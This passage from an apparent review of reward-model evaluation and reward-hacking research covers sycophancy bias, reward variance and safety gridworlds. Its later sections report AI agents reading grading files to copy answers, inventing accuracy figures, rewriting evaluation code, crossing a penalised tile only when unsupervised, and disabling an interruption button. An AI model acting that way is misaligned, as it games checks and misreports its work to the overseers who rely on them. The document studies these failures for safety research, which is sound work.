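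$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

So agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose the initial policy agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, and β is 0.5. Training then raises agreement to 40%. If the policy initially agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward model raises agreement only to 2.7%.

With a strong penalty, average rewards determine whether a behavior becomes more or less common, but a weaker penalty gives more influence to rare responses with very high scores. Suppose a policy agrees half the time. All correcting responses score 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5% score 3, for an average of 0.15. Agreement falls to 42% with β = 1 but rises to 74% with β = 0.5. A minimal-pair test that reports only average differences would wrongly predict a fall in the second case.

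Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward agreement to the people who compare responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bias depends on the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, not on how often they prefer it. Suppose people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction even though people choose agreement more often overall. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the responses, because a person who holds a false belief may prefer a response that shares it.

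In one experiment, users suggested wrong answers to factual questions or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. This is partly to be expected, since the same reward model defined the two groups and selected the responses. But it defined the groups by scoring another language model's responses, so the bias did carry over from one model's writing to another's. The policy also agreed more often after PPO training than before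 it, although this comparison did not separate the two groups of prompts.

### Reward models with different scores, policies with similar ones

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, but by 2024 there was evidence that the most accurate model might not be the best one for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in which reward models with different accuracy led to similarly good policies. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model in Ivison's study that scored highest on the original RewardBench produced the weakest policy. One possible reason was that the benchmarks were too easy or too similar to familiar tests.

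RewardBench 2 can test this possibility because it is harder and most of its prompts are new. It contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, math and safety. In most areas the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good response among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The leading models from the original RewardBench score about 20 points lower on the new version.

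Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies with PPO, each with a different reward model. All the policies started from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Twelve of the reward models came from the same model family as the policies and had learned from similar prompts. Nine of these were reasonably good, and the other three were controls trained on reversed preferences. The remaining five either started from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or had learned from different prompts. The last two columns show correlations with the benchmark across the individual scores that Malik and colleagues published.

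| Reward models | Benchmark score | Score of trained policy | Correlation, trained policy | Correlation, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, strong (9) | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| Matched, weak (3) | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | – | – |
| Mismatched (5) | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 | −0.94 | 0.97 |
| All (17) | 6.1–72.6 | 38.0–60.7 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The benchmark is nearly useless for choosing among the nine strong matched reward models. Their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

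The weak models show that accuracy still matters. The one that scored 6.1, far below chance, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, while the one that scored 22.1 left it almost unchanged at 54.2. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to reject a broken reward model.

Picking the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have meant picking a mismatched one. It scored 72.6, but the policy it produced scored 54.5, barely above the starting point. Among the mismatched models, higher benchmark scores went with worse policies. With only five such models, and the three highest-scoring all based on Llama Instruct, this pattern probably reflects the starting model rather than harm from accuracy itself.

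The overall correlation of 0.72 hides all of this because it depends heavily on the three broken models. The benchmark predicts the results of best-of-16 sampling much better, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

The strong models' policies may look more alike because Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint over several training settings, which leaves out any later decline from reward hacking. The policies may also have reached a limit set by their size or their prompts, since another training method applied to the same language model reached 60.3.

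### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy counts how many pairs of responses a reward model ranks correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, meaning how much the learned reward varies among the responses a particular policy is likely to write.

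Consider four possible responses to a prompt. The policy writes A and B half the time each and almost never writes C or D.

| Response | True rank | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.52 | 1 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Reward model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while reward model 2 ranks only three correctly. But the rewards for the policy's responses have a variance of 0.0001 under the first model and 0.25 under the second. When a policy chooses between A and B with probabilities p and 1 − p, training follows a slope equal to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. The slope is 0.005 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so the policy initially learns to prefer B 50 times as fast with the less accurate model.

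Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time needed to raise any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit rises by a factor of 10. A policy that often wrote C and D would have high variance under reward model 1, so the best reward model depends on the policy it trains.

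The experiments trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five other reward models learned from different mixtures of the language model's own responses and other models' responses. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking of every response but compressed the differences between scores. Although the sixth was perfectly accurate, training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, some of the less accurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward they produced leveled off earlier and sometimes fell.

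After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative because of the models with perfect accuracy and low variance, and does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five ordinary reward models, accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0% as variance rose from 0.31 to 0.63. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

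High variance doesn't guarantee high true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in learned reward. It was inaccurate, so those gains did not lead to the highest true reward.

The theory fits the RewardBench 2 results in two respects. It explains how a reward model can suit one policy and not another, and why best-of-N performance is easier to predict. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. It is not known whether low variance caused the mismatched models to fail. Measuring the variance of all 17 reward models on the initial policy's responses would test this directly.

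### Equal accuracy, different failures

Two reward models with the same accuracy can produce policies that fail in opposite ways. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen reward model with a Llama one. The researchers trained both on comparisons from the same pool, but gave the stronger Qwen model fewer of them so that both were right on about 79.8% of held-out pairs. They then used each reward model to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy, with three runs per combination.

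The researchers asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist, as well as ordinary factual questions.

| Policy and training | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, with Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, with Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
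| Llama, with Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, with Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

The benchmark score could not have predicted this difference, but a targeted comparison predicted the Qwen reward model's half of it. On responses from before training, that model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations for the two policies. Both policies then invented details more often. The Llama reward model scored avoiding the question neither higher nor lower on the Qwen policy's initial responses. It scored avoidance higher only on responses from after training, so a test on that policy before training would have missed the problem.

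Agreement with users barely changed in any of the four combinations, which is consistent with the condition Shapira and colleagues derived. Both reward models gave about the same score to responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion and to responses that did not, so training rewarded neither kind much more than the other. The policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the rates might be very different in larger models.

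### When correcting one bias moves another

If a minimal-pair test reveals a length bias, developers can correct for it by penalizing length. Lamparth and colleagues found that this can create a different problem, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model from the Skywork family and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. They compared three values of λ, with four runs each.

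| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice exam would have judged the correction successful. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or open-ended accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

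The worked pair suggests how this might happen. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, so at λ = 8 it lowers the score by about 0.72 points. Deleting it recovers those points and whatever the reward model already deducts for hedging. A penalty meant to reduce padding therefore also penalizes expressions of doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results of a correction by two questions: whether the true reward rises, and whether another unwanted property changes.

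| | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They prove that no score based on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish these four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test set the same and varies only the initial policy. Each of four initial policies leads to a different result. As in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, the trained policy may produce behavior unlike anything in the test set.

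When Lamparth and colleagues pooled responses to many prompts, a published length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On math problems, best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

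This is a serious objection to testing and correcting biases one at a time, but there are several replies. The training experiment used an unusually blunt correction, a fixed penalty per token, without estimating how much the reward model favored length. In the math test by Fein and colleagues, that reward model already tended to penalize long answers, so the correction may have strengthened an existing bias. The lower accuracy could also have come directly from shorter responses having less room for reasoning, in which case the higher confidence would be a side effect rather than the cause.

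Second, more careful corrections can work. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from five reward models, average best-of-64 accuracy on new math problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Lamparth and colleagues, whose paper shares its first two authors with Fein and colleagues' paper, report that this method still improved results with four of the five reward models. Neither result rules out a change in some other bias. None of the 30 published corrections Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the measurements needed to rule out such a substitution, so the survey does not show how common it is.

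Third, a correlation between two properties does not by itself predict how a bias will change. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no statistically significant effect on agreement, although one might have expected an increase because the Reddit responses that endorsed the user were shorter. However, the training experiment used different questions.

The objection also applies to a proposal by Shapira and colleagues, who derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. They prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce, but not that confidence or length would stay the same. They have not yet trained a policy with this penalty.

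Minimal pairs are still useful for finding a bias, but confirming a correction requires responses from policies trained with and without it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence, agreement and correctness in both sets of responses, and repeating the test with a second initial policy. Best-of-N sampling can replace full training as a check that needs less compute. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such measurements can distinguish the four cases, but only for the properties measured. A check limited to length, confidence and agreement might have missed the policies in Wang and colleagues' study that learned to avoid factual questions.

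## Small safety tasks rerun on language models

Most tests of language reward models examine the reward to infer what a policy might learn from it. Researchers can also choose a reward whose flaw they know exactly and observe how an agent responds to it. Leike and colleagues built their 2017 gridworlds for this purpose, and two 2026 papers reported how language models behave in them.

### Four gridworlds and their hidden scores

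Each gridworld has a visible reward and a performance function, a score hidden from the agent. In most tasks, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The original agents used the deep reinforcement learning algorithms A2C and Rainbow and trained for a million steps on each task.

| Task | Visible reward | Hidden score | What the original agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 3 points for entering an arrow tile clockwise | Clockwise moves minus counterclockwise moves | Moved back and forth instead of completing laps |
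| Tomato Watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | Stood in a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Absent Supervisor | Loses 30 for crossing a yellow tile, but only if a supervisor is present | Loses 30 for crossing it in any case | Crossed the tile when the supervisor was absent |
| Safe Interruptibility | Reaching the goal, though a tile on the way freezes the agent in half of episodes | The same reward, counting only episodes without an interruption | A2C pressed a button that disables the interruption, Rainbow did not |

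The Boat Race track has eight cells, four of them with arrows. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping onto an arrow and back off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, which is the same rate. The visible reward therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer laps.

In all four tasks, a designer wrote the reward by hand and included the flaw on purpose, so the tasks do not test how an algorithm infers a reward from human data or show how often a learned reward will contain the flaw. They can show what an agent does with a flawed reward, which is still relevant to learned rewards because policy training works the same way wherever the reward came from. The spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task and the boat that goes back and forth both resulted from a search for behavior that a flawed reward scores highly. Leike and colleagues warned that reward gaming could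 recur with a learned reward that is slightly wrong where people have given little feedback.

### What untrained language models did

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the grids to GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which (Thinking) reasons at length before it acts. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps on each task. The prompt showed the grid, the letter that marks the agent, the four possible moves and the last few steps. It did not describe the task, the reward or any safety concern.

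The table compares their Boat Race scores with those of two policies, which follow from the rules. It also includes the result of telling one model to complete laps.

| Boat Race, 50 steps | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Steady laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Back and forth on one arrow (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
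| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told the goal | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini's behavior as an exploit loop. In one episode, it began moving between two cells after step 36 and continued even after noting the oscillation in its reasoning. But a model that gamed the reward from the start would score about 25 and 0, and no untrained model came close. Two of them lost about 19 points of visible reward, a poor result even by the flawed measure. The prompts also never included the rewards the models had earned, so the models had no visible reward to pursue. These scores are better evidence of confusion about the task than of reward hacking.

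Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden score by 31 points, closing more than half of its 57-point gap with the Thinking version. Çağatan and Zhao emphasize the gap that remained and conclude that an unclear prompt is not the main cause of the failure. The remaining gap could also reflect weaker planning. Giving the Instruct version the same 16,000-token limit as the Thinking version did not help (−10.2).

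Absent Supervisor produces a clear gap between the two scores, but the gap also has an innocent explanation. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which used the same task, reports that the shortcut over the yellow tile takes 3 steps and the way around it takes 9. With a supervisor present in half of episodes, three simple policies would score as follows.

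| Absent Supervisor | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Never crosses the tile (calculated) | 41 | 41 |
| Always crosses it (calculated) | 32 | 17 |
| Crosses only when unsupervised (calculated) | 44 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |

The two best models score slightly below a policy that always crosses the tile. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. The task is supposed to detect agents that behave differently when the supervisor is absent, but these models scored badly because they stepped on a tile whose penalty nobody had told them about.

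Safe Interruptibility has the opposite problem, because a model can pass it by mistake. The direct route takes 8 steps, so it earns 42 points without an interruption and loses 50 with one, for an average visible reward of −4 and a hidden score of 42. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored −1.6 and 41.3, close to what an agent indifferent to interruption would score. But its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile, marked I, for an item to collect. When it walked onto the tile and could no longer move, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". An agent that seeks out such tiles is not indifferent to interruption, but it gets full marks on this map because the tile lies on the only route to the goal. Moving the tile a few cells off the route would distinguish an agent that seeks it out from an indifferent one.

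The Tomato Watering results are ambiguous for a similar reason. GPT-5-mini had a visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, so it must have spent time in the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, so it stayed out. Neither model was told that tomatoes mattered or what the bucket did. A model might enter an unexplained cell out of something like curiosity, and that counts as tampering in the score.

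### Training on the visible reward

Training removes much of this ambiguity because the reward shapes the policy directly. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, which samples several episodes from the same start and reinforces those with above-average reward. Before training, all four models did very badly on both measures, with little or no gap between the two.

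In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, close to the calculated scores for going back and forth on one arrow. The smaller models learned the same loop, as A2C and Rainbow had in 2017.

In Absent Supervisor, the visible reward rose at every model size and the hidden score stayed below it. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden, which fits a policy that always crosses the tile. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden, although its training stopped before the scores had settled. A policy that always crosses cannot have a hidden score above 17, so this model must have taken the long way in some episodes. Its scores are close to those of an agent that crosses only when unsupervised, so despite its higher hidden score, the larger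 model is probably the one that behaves differently when the supervisor is absent, which is the failure the task tests for.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to poor exploration, because the models settle on a rewarding habit before they find the safe policy. They tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer history and a bonus for varied output, but none of these removed the gap. A simpler explanation may be that the visible reward doesn't favor the safe policy. Laps earn the same visible reward as going back and forth, so an agent that discovered laps would have no reason to keep doing them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns 6 points more than the safe route when there is no supervisor. Even perfect exploration would therefore lead to a hidden score of about 29 there, not 41, and closing the rest of the gap would require a different reward.

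Poor exploration better explains the failures in Island Navigation, where the visible reward and the hidden score are identical. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, because a short episode collects fewer −1 penalties than a long, unsuccessful one. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal instead. Walking into the water resembles the early exit in EarlyTerm−, where a negative reward on every step makes ending the episode attractive. In Island Navigation, however, the exit is only a local optimum, since reaching the goal gives a much higher reward. A derivation on three states therefore correctly predicts that a language model with billions of parameters can err toward ending episodes early.

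### Text versions of the same tasks

If a gridworld measures a general tendency, a model should behave similarly when the same conflict appears in an office task. Gallego tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five gridworlds and five written scenarios modeled on them. In the counterpart of Boat Race, the model processes ten support tickets. Resolving a ticket adds 1 to both the visible reward and the hidden score, while closing it unresolved adds 3 to the visible reward and subtracts 1 from the hidden score.

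Gallego mainly studied EPO-Safe, a method in which the model receives a one-bit warning after a dangerous action and writes rules for itself to use in the next round. The median number of warnings fell to zero in all five written scenarios with both models, so the method did carry over from the gridworlds. But Gallego's claim that the scenarios "fully replicate the gridworld findings" is too strong for models with an ordinary prompt and no warnings.

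| Task | Visible reward, intended behavior | Visible reward, shortcut | Models with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects (grid) | 43 | 45 | Mostly took the shortcut |
| Database migration (text) | 46 | 48 | Took the shortcut |
| Absent Supervisor, unsupervised (grid) | 41 | 47 | Took the shortcut |
| Compliance review, no auditor (text) | 39 | 27 | Took the shortcut |
| Boat Race, 20 steps (grid) | 10 | 10 | Behaved as intended |
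| Support tickets (text) | 10 | 30 | Took the shortcut on every ticket |

The results agree for Side Effects and the database task, where the shortcut is worth 2 extra points in both versions. Both models completed laps in Boat Race, but in the ticket task they closed all ten tickets without resolving any. The incentive changed along with the story, because gaming the visible reward gains nothing in Boat Race but triples that reward in the ticket task. The difference in behavior is therefore weak evidence about whether text makes a model more likely to cheat.

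The compliance review is also a weak copy of Absent Supervisor because skipping through the documents earns less visible reward than reading them, even with no auditor present. Models that skipped were therefore making a mistake by either measure. When they could reflect on their visible reward between rounds, both models corrected the mistake without any safety warning.

Claude's Boat Race scores contradict Gallego's further claim that reflecting on reward alone turned it from a safe player into a reward hacker. Its hidden score fell from 20 to −10, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, and a policy that earns less of the given reward has not hacked it. Claude could have exploited the task by going back and forth, but that would have kept the reward at 10, so these scores rule out that it did.

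### Tasks that offer a shortcut

Three benchmarks from 2026 put the choice between honest work and a shortcut into settings closer to the ones where companies use AI agents.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, code optimization and file reconstruction. Thaman followed the common evaluation practice of leaving grading files where the agent can read them, and did not deliberately plant loopholes. In one task, the agent has to extract identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used only two calls because it found a grading file that listed the answers and copied them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as its trained model.

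Rates of such behavior ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but less emphasis on reinforcement learning afterward, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Repairs such as removing access to grading files and checking each step lowered the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant loss in task success.

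Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the shortcut in the data. An agent has to build a model that predicts a number, and its score depends on a public test set. In the version with the highest rate of cheating, the target for a row from source e, such as one user or device, is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The features x predict the first term. The offset b_e is unrelated to x, but an agent can estimate it by averaging the training targets from the same source. This lowers the error on the public test set, which contains the same sources, but fails on a hidden test set with new ones.

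Two language models checked each submission for reward hacking and flagged 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8%.

The 57.1% may include ordinary optimization, which the judges could label as hacking. Estimating an offset for each customer is a standard technique that works well if the same customers will return, and half of the runs included no instruction to generalize to new sources. The other half included an explicit warning against leakage and overlapping sources. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, which is better evidence that agents did what they had been told not to do. On a third task, where the labels were random and no honest method could beat 50%, the judges found hacking in only 16.3% of runs.

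Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, detected cheating without judges. They gave text games such as Wordle a simulated file system with planted opportunities to cheat: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, and files that let the agent read or alter an opponent's instructions. A program records every use. Across 12 models, the average rate of use was 34.8% for the bug, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for the solution file and 3.8% for altering the opponent's instructions. The program detects use reliably, but the agent's intent is less certain, because the prompt does not forbid opening other files and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do so out of curiosity. Repeated use is stronger evidence of intent. In ten-game Wordle sessions, models often needed several games to find the solution file, but after using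 it once they almost always used it again.

Across the benchmarks, agents cheat more when honest work is harder. Thaman's difficult versions have more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes, and all 13 models cheated more often on them. Roth and colleagues found that cheating increased with difficulty for most of the models and games they tested. In BaitBench, the cheating rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, where the honest pattern is easier to find. The task with overlapping sources did not follow this trend.

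### Reward hacking in released models

In June 2025 the evaluation organization METR reported that released models were reward hacking in its tests. According to Roth and colleagues, METR found that o3 did so in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Prasad and colleagues report that the reward hacking METR saw included rewriting parts of the evaluation software while it ran.

Tomato Watering has the same structure, since the agent changes the measurement but not the thing being measured. Leike and colleagues described that failure in 2017, more than seven years before METR's report. A designer had placed the bucket on their small grid, so the task gave no evidence of whether or how often a language model would find such an opportunity by itself. Boat Race imitates the video game CoastRunners, in which an agent had already exploited its reward in 2016, so it was not a forecast.

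o3 also cheats in the later benchmarks, but at different rates. Thaman recorded exploits by o3 in 11.8% of standard tasks and 19.6% of difficult ones. In the text games, o3 used a planted bug in 35% of attempts and a solution file in 29%, but never touched the opponent's instructions. An evaluator could have learned from any one of these figures that o3 sometimes cheats, but could not have soundly estimated the 30% rate from it.

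The other well-known case is the flattery that OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4o in April 2025. Çağatan and Zhao cite it as an example of reward hacking that persists in models trained on human preferences. It is closer to reward learning than anything METR saw, because such training relies on people's judgments rather than a program that checks the result. No gridworld resembles it, since none contains a person whose approval the agent could win. The minimal pairs that test reward models for agreement with users check for this flattery much more directly.

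### Occurrence, rate and ranking

Researchers can use a small task to predict that a failure will occur, how often, or which of several models will show it most. The evidence is much stronger for some of these predictions than for others.

The finding that carries over best to language models is that a failure occurs at all. The Boat Race loop appeared in A2C, in Rainbow and in trained language models of four sizes. Observing a failure is also more informative than not observing one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, but given the number of attempts, that result is consistent with true cheating rates of up to 1.3%. On the difficult versions, they cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of attempts, respectively.

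How often agents cheat depends heavily on details of the setting. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents on *autoresearch*, an open-source project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. They saw no clear cheating, even after they added pressure and impossible targets, whereas most of the agents in BaitBench cheated more than half the time. In another pilot experiment, cheating fell from two runs in three to none in three when they added one line asking the agent to log its experiments, but three runs per condition are far too few to show that the line helped. In BaitBench, where logging was already standard, also asking agents to assess the validity of each logged experiment made no difference to the cheating rate (55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it).

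Prompting a model to look for exploits tests whether it can find them, which may differ from what training makes it do unasked. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B learned from examples of exploits and then faced 13 new types. When prompted to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them, so this test alone would have made the models look equally risky. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

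Separate work by EleutherAI suggests that prompted examples also differ in form. The researchers tried to estimate how likely a model was to cheat, while cheating was still rare, by supplying the start of its reasoning. Openings written by a copy of the model that had been trained on exploits were more natural for the model and led to more exploits than openings written by other, prompted language models. Even with these openings, the method underestimated the true rate by orders of magnitude early in training.

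Rankings hold up within a benchmark but not between benchmarks. Thaman's standard and difficult tasks put the 13 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across the published rates. BaitBench and the text games have four models in common:

| Model | BaitBench | Text games, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
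| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

The rank correlation between BaitBench and the text games is exactly zero. Four models are too few to establish that the two benchmarks are unrelated, but someone who used BaitBench to choose the most honest model for the text games would have picked Kimi, which cheated in those games twice as often as Claude or GPT-5.4.

Even within the text games, how often a model cheats in one way poorly predicts how often it cheats in another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of attempts but opened the solution file in only 10%, while o3 read the instructions in 0% and opened the solution file in 29%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between using the solution file and using the bug is 0.01. This is partly due to noise, since each model had only about 25 attempts at the bug, which gives a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, about as large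 as the spread between models. "Reward hacking" may still refer to several largely unrelated tendencies, as Desai and colleagues found for benchmarks of bias and refusal.

The best quantitative forecast comes from running small models on the same task as the large model. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding problems with a loophole in the grading and tried to predict the training step at which at least half of a model's answers would exploit it. The share of answers that exploited the loophole before training was a poor predictor by itself. Some models that exploited it more at the start took longer to reach the 50% threshold, and the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing.

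Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model's answer is correct, an exploit, or neither. At every step it draws a batch of answers B from the current probabilities S and then updates them, in simplified form, by

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The factor α strengthens or weakens each existing tendency, β adds new ones, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Both α and β depend on the whole batch, so an exploit that succeeds on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted α and β to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the results of eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model, using only answers it gave before training.

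The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the setups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Running each setup five times and taking the median gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same setup vary so much. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to order the problems so that training continued 96.6% longer before exploits became dominant.

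In this case the small run predicted a rate over time and a ranking, which none of the gridworlds or shortcut benchmarks has done. The prediction was easier because the small and large runs shared nearly everything, including the problems, loopholes and model family. The ranking also compared training setups, not different companies' models. Forecasting results for a new loophole, or for a model hundreds of times larger, would be a much harder test.

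## How to build a better diagnostic task

The gridworld scores of language models were hard to interpret because nobody had worked out beforehand what a confused model and a reward-hacking model would each score. A designer can do most of this work before training anything:

1. State the failure as a claim that a result could contradict.
2. Derive the behavior that the failure would cause.
3. Build a matched version of the task without the cause.
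4. Run a learner with the defect planted in it, and another known to be free of it.
5. Vary one difficulty setting and predict where the score should change.
6. Compute the best possible score.
7. Write down in advance what should happen in a larger system.

Risk-averse demonstrators make a good worked example because none of the DERAIL tasks covers them.

### A claim about risk aversion

A demonstrator can take 3 points for sure or gamble on an even chance of a prize or nothing. The prize is worth 8 points, so the gamble is worth 4 on average, but the demonstrator takes the 3. The learner knows what points are worth and has to infer the value of the prize, R. If it assumes that people maximize their average payoff, it concludes that R/2 is at most 3, so R is at most 6. Later the learner can have either 7 points or the prize, both for sure. It takes the 7 points and ends up with one point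 less than the prize was worth.

Suppose a risk-averse person declines to gamble for a prize. The claim is that a learner that assumes people maximize their average payoff will undervalue that prize, even when it is later offered without risk. Bean and colleagues recommend also listing what a definition excludes. The definition here excludes losses and gambles with unknown odds.

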